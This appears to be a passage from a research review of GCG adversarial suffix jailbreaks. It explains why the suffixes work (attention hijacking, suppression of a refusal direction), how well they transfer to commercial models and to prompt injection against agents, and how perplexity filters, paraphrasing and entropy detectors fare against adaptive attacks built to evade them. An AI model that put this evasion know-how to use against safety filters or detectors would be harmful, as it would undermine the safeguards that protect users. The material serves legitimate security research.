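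A suffix optimized on one request can also work on others, which similarity between models does not explain. Two proposed explanations are based on what happens inside a model after it reads the suffix and before it starts its reply.

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied attention, the part of a language model that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. They ran GCG 1,200 times on Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, using one request per run, and tried the suffixes on 741 harmful requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

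The suffix acts mainly through the markers that come between the user's message and the reply. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to these markers, which made nearly all of them fail. Blocking the suffix's direct influence on the reply seldom made them fail. When the researchers forced the reply to open affirmatively, blocking the suffix's influence through the markers still defeated most attacks, so the suffix must do more than elicit the words "Sure, here is". In a reverse test, they copied the attention output at the markers from successful attacks into failed ones, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

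They measured the suffix's share of this influence with a dominance score:

dominance = (s · t) / (t · t)

In this formula, t is the list of numbers that attention adds at the last marker in a given layer, and s is the part of t that comes from the suffix. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The scores for all parts of the input add up to 1, so a suffix score near 1 leaves almost nothing for the request. GCG suffixes scored about one and a half times as high as other kinds of added text, including a hand-written jailbreak, while the request's score fell sharply.

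Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to have higher scores. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was a moderate 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest. The experiments that block or restore attention are better evidence, because they show that the flow from suffix to markers is a cause of success and not just correlated with it.

Eddoubi and colleagues found a limit to this account. When they used GCG to optimize tokens placed before the request, the attacks succeeded even though attention in most layers stayed mainly on the request. They measured attention from the opening of the reply rather than from the markers, so this is not an exact test of the same mechanism. Still, it suggests that suffixes succeed by dominating attention, but that not every string GCG finds needs to do so.

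The other account concerns what the model does with the information once it arrives. At each token, a model holds a long list of numbers, its activations. The account relies on a finding by Arditi and colleagues (2024) that models represent whether to refuse along roughly one direction in these activations. This refusal direction is the average activations over harmful requests minus the average over harmless ones. Adding it to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model answer harmful ones.

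Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used this direction, r, to define a suffix's push:

push = (a · r) − (b · r)

where a is the activations for the request alone and b is the activations for the request with the suffix. If a request scores 8 along the refusal direction by itself and 3 with the suffix attached, the push is 5. A separate measure, the orthogonal shift, captures how far the suffix moves the activations in all other directions.

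Ball and colleagues generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. They tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 pairs per model, and checked which measures predicted success. A larger push was associated with more success on all four models. With the other measures at their averages, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen2.5-3B and about 3 on Llama-3.2-1B. The orthogonal shift mattered less, and it raised the odds on some models and lowered them on others. On Vicuna, the strongest predictor was how far the request lay along the refusal direction without a suffix.

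Similarity of meaning between requests accounted for less than 5% of the variation in success on every model, so a suffix made for one request does not work mainly on others about the same subject. This fits the idea that a universal suffix acts on refusal in general.

The two accounts are compatible. If the suffix reduces the request's influence on the last tokens before the reply, the signal that the request is harmful should weaken there, and the activations should move away from refusal. Ben-Tov and colleagues make this connection themselves. The push away from refusal explains less than the attention result because it is measured just before the model refuses or complies, when a model about to comply would be expected to have moved away from refusal. It is still unclear why certain nonsense strings have this effect.

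Both papers mainly study different requests on the same model. Ball and colleagues also tested transfer between two models, with 9,900 pairs in each direction. A larger push predicted success for suffixes transferred from Llama-3.2 to Qwen. They found no significant effect from Qwen to Llama-3.2, probably because very few of those attacks succeeded. There is therefore good evidence that the refusal direction is part of why suffixes are universal, but little evidence yet that it explains transfer between models.

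### Transfer to newer commercial models

Results from 2026 suggest that ordinary GCG suffixes transfer poorly to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) used transferred GCG suffixes as a baseline. The suffixes succeeded on 31.33% of requests to GPT-4.1, compared with 16.33% for unaltered requests, and on none to GPT-5. Every other existing attack in the comparison also scored zero on GPT-5, so the result is not evidence of a specific defence against suffixes. Filters that check the model's replies stopped some attacks, so the rates describe the whole product and not the model alone.

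Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested GCG for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page in the hope that an AI agent will read it and carry it out. Strings that GCG optimized on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, hijacked that model in 24.1% of attempts. Strings optimized on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. These results are only indirect evidence about refusal, because the hidden instructions were not necessarily ones a model would refuse.

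Modified versions of GCG have done better on some targets. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo with a suffix found on Vicuna-7B, but low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models. *SlotGCG* (2026) also searches on Vicuna-7B, tests on the same 388 requests as Zou and colleagues, and reports strong transfer to a group of models that includes GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Poor transfer of the 2023 method therefore does not prove that these models resist optimized strings in general.

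No one appears to have published a test of GCG transfer on the commercial models current in December 2026. The newest model tested in these 2026 studies is GPT-5.

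## Perplexity filters and the comparison with computer vision

Zou and colleagues warned that language models might repeat the history of image classifiers. Adversarial images still fool vision systems, and developers almost never use the best defences against them. These defences need a lot of computation, make the classifier less accurate on ordinary images, and usually stop only a narrowly defined kind of attack. Safety training is likewise a repair to a model that has already learned to produce harmful text. Given the history of vision, Zou and colleagues suggested that researchers consider "rigorous wholesale alternatives".

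Some researchers had tried to detect adversarial images instead of classifying them correctly. These detectors "universally failed", in the words of Zou and colleagues, because finding an image that fooled both the classifier and the detector was no harder than fooling the classifier alone. A serious test of a defence must include adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that defence.

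GCG looked easy to detect because most of its suffixes are gibberish. By September 2023, two groups had tested filters that measure how improbable a prompt's text is.

### Perplexity and short windows

The usual measure is perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, define it for a text of n tokens as:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it))

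Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability of the tokens. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. GCG suffixes have high perplexity because the search chooses tokens only for their effect on the model's reply, so it readily combines tokens that rarely occur together.

Averaging over a long prompt can hide a suffix's high perplexity. Suppose 80 ordinary tokens have an average negative log probability of 3, and the 20 suffix tokens that follow have an average of 9. The average over all 100 tokens is 4.2, which gives a perplexity of about 67, while the suffix alone has a perplexity of about 8,100. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would pass this prompt if it scored the whole text, but would flag it if it scored windows of 10 tokens. With only 10 ordinary tokens before the suffix, the overall average would be 7 and the perplexity about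 1,100, enough to flag the whole text. Short windows therefore matter most when the prompt is long.

### What the first filters caught

Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 prompts they had made with GCG and about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven sources. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. All were above 200, except those that still ended in the row of exclamation marks the search starts with.

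A perplexity threshold alone worked poorly because some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the GCG prompts. Many of these ordinary prompts were single words or short phrases containing foreign words, mathematics, computer code or spelling mistakes. GCG prompts are longer because they contain a full request and a suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on each prompt's perplexity and length. It caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test data. On a score that penalizes missed attacks more than false alarms, it reached 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for a threshold of 1,000.

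The classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test data because they read like ordinary prose. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) found the same weakness on a larger scale in *Breaking the Assumptions*, where a perplexity filter flagged nothing in 3,000 tests with fluent jailbreak prompts.

Alon and Kamfonas tested only suffixes made without regard to the filter. Neel Jain and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They used each of five open models to measure the perplexity of the prompts sent to it, with one filter for the whole prompt and another for windows of 10 tokens. They set each threshold at the highest value for any AdvBench request without a suffix, so the filters let all of these harmful requests through and reacted only to an added suffix. On every model, at most 1% of GCG prompts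 passed the whole-prompt filter, and none passed the windowed filter.

The filters also flagged many harmless prompts. On a standard set of ordinary instructions, the whole-prompt filter flagged an average of 6.3% and the windowed filter 8.9%, with the latter ranging from 2.5% to 16% depending on the model. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, the windowed filter would raise about 89 false alarms for every attack it caught. Jain and colleagues considered this far too many to block flagged prompts outright, but thought the filter could help select prompts for further checks.

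The adaptive attack used GCG to lower the prompt's perplexity as well as GCG's usual loss, but the search could not do both well. When perplexity had enough weight for nearly every prompt to pass the whole-prompt filter, the success rate before filtering was 32%, and only about a fifth of the prompts passed the windowed filter. Increasing that weight further made the attack useless. One variant kept a 52% success rate, but the windowed filter caught about two-thirds of its prompts.

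### Paraphrasing

A suffix depends on its exact tokens, so rewording the prompt should break it. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before the target model read it. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | GCG suffix | GCG suffix, paraphrased | No suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

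Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It helped little with Alpaca, which answers nearly all harmful requests even without the suffix. Alpaca's attack success rate still fell slightly, because ChatGPT sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request.

Paraphrasing made answers to harmless instructions worse, by about 10% on Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% on Guanaco. This may be partly because ChatGPT occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it. The researchers confirmed that an attacker with access to the paraphrasing model's weights could defeat the defence. They expected this to be much harder for an attacker who did not know which model did the paraphrasing.

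A milder defence split the prompt's tokens into smaller pieces without changing the text. It reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna only from 79% to 52%. It also made Vicuna slightly more willing to answer harmful requests that had no suffix, perhaps because safety training had used only normally tokenised text.

### How text differs from images

GCG does not get past the perplexity filter as easily as researchers used to image attacks would have expected. An image attacker can adjust thousands of pixels slightly to satisfy both the classifier and the detector. GCG can only swap whole tokens in a 20-token suffix, and a swap that makes the desired reply more likely can easily make the text less plausible. A longer suffix does not necessarily help, because it has many more possible values and the search can still test only a small fraction of them. Allowing larger pixel changes, by contrast,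 gives an image attacker better options without extra computation.

Image attackers usually have to keep their changes too small to see. This limit is a proxy for keeping the correct label the same, since a classifier makes no mistake by answering "dog" if the attacker has turned a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. Changes to text tokens are always visible, but people do not normally inspect the prompts sent to a chatbot, and a harmful answer is a failure whatever the prompt looked like. An attacker therefore has no reason to hide a suffix until the developer installs a detector, such as a perplexity filter.

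Jain and colleagues estimated that attacking a language model takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacking an image classifier. One gradient calculation can be enough to fool an image classifier, while the GCG run they took as their standard needed 513,000 model evaluations across two models. For language models, they proposed limiting the attacker's computation rather than the size of the change, which is the limit image researchers use. Under that rule, a defence that makes an attack require a hundred times more computation is valuable even if it can still fail.

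The amount of computation GCG needs is also a problem for defenders, because the most successful defence for image classifiers is adversarial training. At each training step, the developer attacks the current model and trains it to give the right answer anyway. Attacking an image classifier takes fewer than ten gradient calculations per step, but finding a single GCG suffix can take hours, and training needs a great many. Zou and colleagues left open whether adversarial training would work on language models, and whether it would make them less capable, as it does with image classifiers.

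Jain and colleagues tried a substitute for full adversarial training that takes less compute, mixing harmful prompts written by people into the training data. This had almost no effect on GCG, which still succeeded on 95% to 96% of requests. When they also trained the model away from harmful replies, it repeated the same word for almost any prompt. Since the training data contained no optimized suffixes, the experiment shows little about what full adversarial training could achieve.

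He, Lin and colleagues (2026) say in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that adversarial training still takes too much computation to use at scale. Newer methods avoid the search over tokens by altering the numbers inside the model, which vary continuously like pixels. He and colleagues' version cut the computation per training step by about 30%, with a moderate loss of robustness. They tested it on language models that classify text, so it is unclear how well it would work for chatbots.

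Another difference is that some suffixes are partly readable, while the changes that fool an image classifier usually mean nothing to a person. Although nothing in the search favours readable text, Zou and colleagues found a suffix containing a phrase that resembled an instruction to restate the request and begin with agreement, which is close to what the loss rewards. They had the impression that such phrases were more common when they optimized a suffix on several requests and models, but they did not measure this, and many suffixes had no readable structure.

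### Whether text favours defenders

Jain and colleagues concluded that simple filters and rewording might protect language models better than similar defences had protected image classifiers. Developers can keep their filters secret, and searching over text was slow and clumsy. They cautioned that "this weakness of text optimizers may rapidly change in the future."

Later attacks produced suffixes that read like normal text. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) tested detectors on 1,012 prompts from five attack methods, including GCG and several that aim for fluency, and on 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to have the same range of perplexity as the fluent attacks. Whole-prompt perplexity did not separate the two groups, which shows that a filter needs some other signal once attackers can match the perplexity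 of ordinary text. This result follows from how they chose the harmless prompts, so it does not measure how often a filter would fail in normal use.

Their own detector looks for a lasting change partway through the prompt. At each token, it measures entropy, which is high when the model is unsure what comes next. It then computes z, the difference from the typical entropy in the developer's fixed instructions, divided by the typical spread there. A running total adds up these values but never falls below zero:

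W = max(0, previous W + z)

The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold, say 40. One surprising token with a z of 8 raises W from 0 to 8, and later tokens with negative values bring it back to 0. Twenty tokens in a row with a z of 2 raise it to 40 and trigger the alarm. W jumped on GCG suffixes, climbed gradually on fluent suffixes, and kept returning to 0 on harmless prompts.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Across six models, the new detector scored 0.77 to 0.85, and the best windowed perplexity filter for each model scored 0.74 to 0.83. Flagging every prompt would score 0.67 on this test, so neither detector is close to reliable. The improvement came from the running total, not entropy. On Llama-2-7B, the entropy version scored 0.82, while a running total of negative log probabilities,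 the values that perplexity averages, scored 0.87. Alshaalan and Rodrigues expect that attackers may adapt to their detector too.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, tested adaptive attacks more thoroughly. Their filter estimates the probability of each token from how often it followed the previous token in a trillion tokens of text, without using a neural network, and computes perplexity over windows of eight tokens. They set the threshold so that 99.9% of real text passed. The filter stopped almost all unadapted GCG prompts, but when they adapted GCG to the filter, its average success rate across ten models fell only from 28% to 24%. The success rate of the study's most successful attack, which uses random search, fell from 89% to 82%.

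Boreiko and colleagues concluded that the low success rates of the adaptive attacks in *Baseline Defenses* had created "a false sense of security". The two results are not directly comparable, because the earlier filters were much stricter and flagged 6% to 9% of ordinary instructions. When they lowered the threshold so that only 95% of real text would pass, the random-search attack struggled to exceed 25% success on Llama-2-7B, compared with 90% without a filter. A filter can therefore weaken an adaptive attack considerably if the developer accepts rejecting about one ordinary text in 20.

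The filter would burden some users more than others. At the original threshold, it rejected 0.3% of a set of English requests, but 29% of the same requests in German and 69% in Finnish. It rejected none in Chinese or Korean. The text used to build the filter was officially all in English.

The difficulty of searching over text also makes defences hard to judge. In *Position*, first posted in February 2025, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that attacks and defences are harder to study in language models than they were in image models. Unlike a wrong label on an image, "harmful" text has no formal definition, and there is no natural limit on which prompts to consider. Automated search is so inefficient that the best attacks often come from human experts, so developers have no dependable way to find a model's worst failures. Jain and colleagues counted weak search as an advantage for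 the defender, but it also means that a defence can pass its tests simply because the attacks were poor.

Rando and colleagues argue that the same harmful information can take so many forms that nobody can fully specify or check what a chatbot must avoid. This is their answer to the view that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs in every context, while an image classifier must label a picture of guacamole "guacamole" and never give that label to a cat. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but see little improvement in the worst case. For scientific work, they recommend narrower problems with precise rules. The n-gram filter is one such rule, since it sets the same numerical limit for every attack on how unusual its text can be.

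Evidence since 2025 suggests that simple defences cannot rely on attackers' search algorithms being weak. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new search algorithms, mainly by recombining parts of earlier ones. These outperformed more than 30 existing algorithms but still need access to a model's weights.
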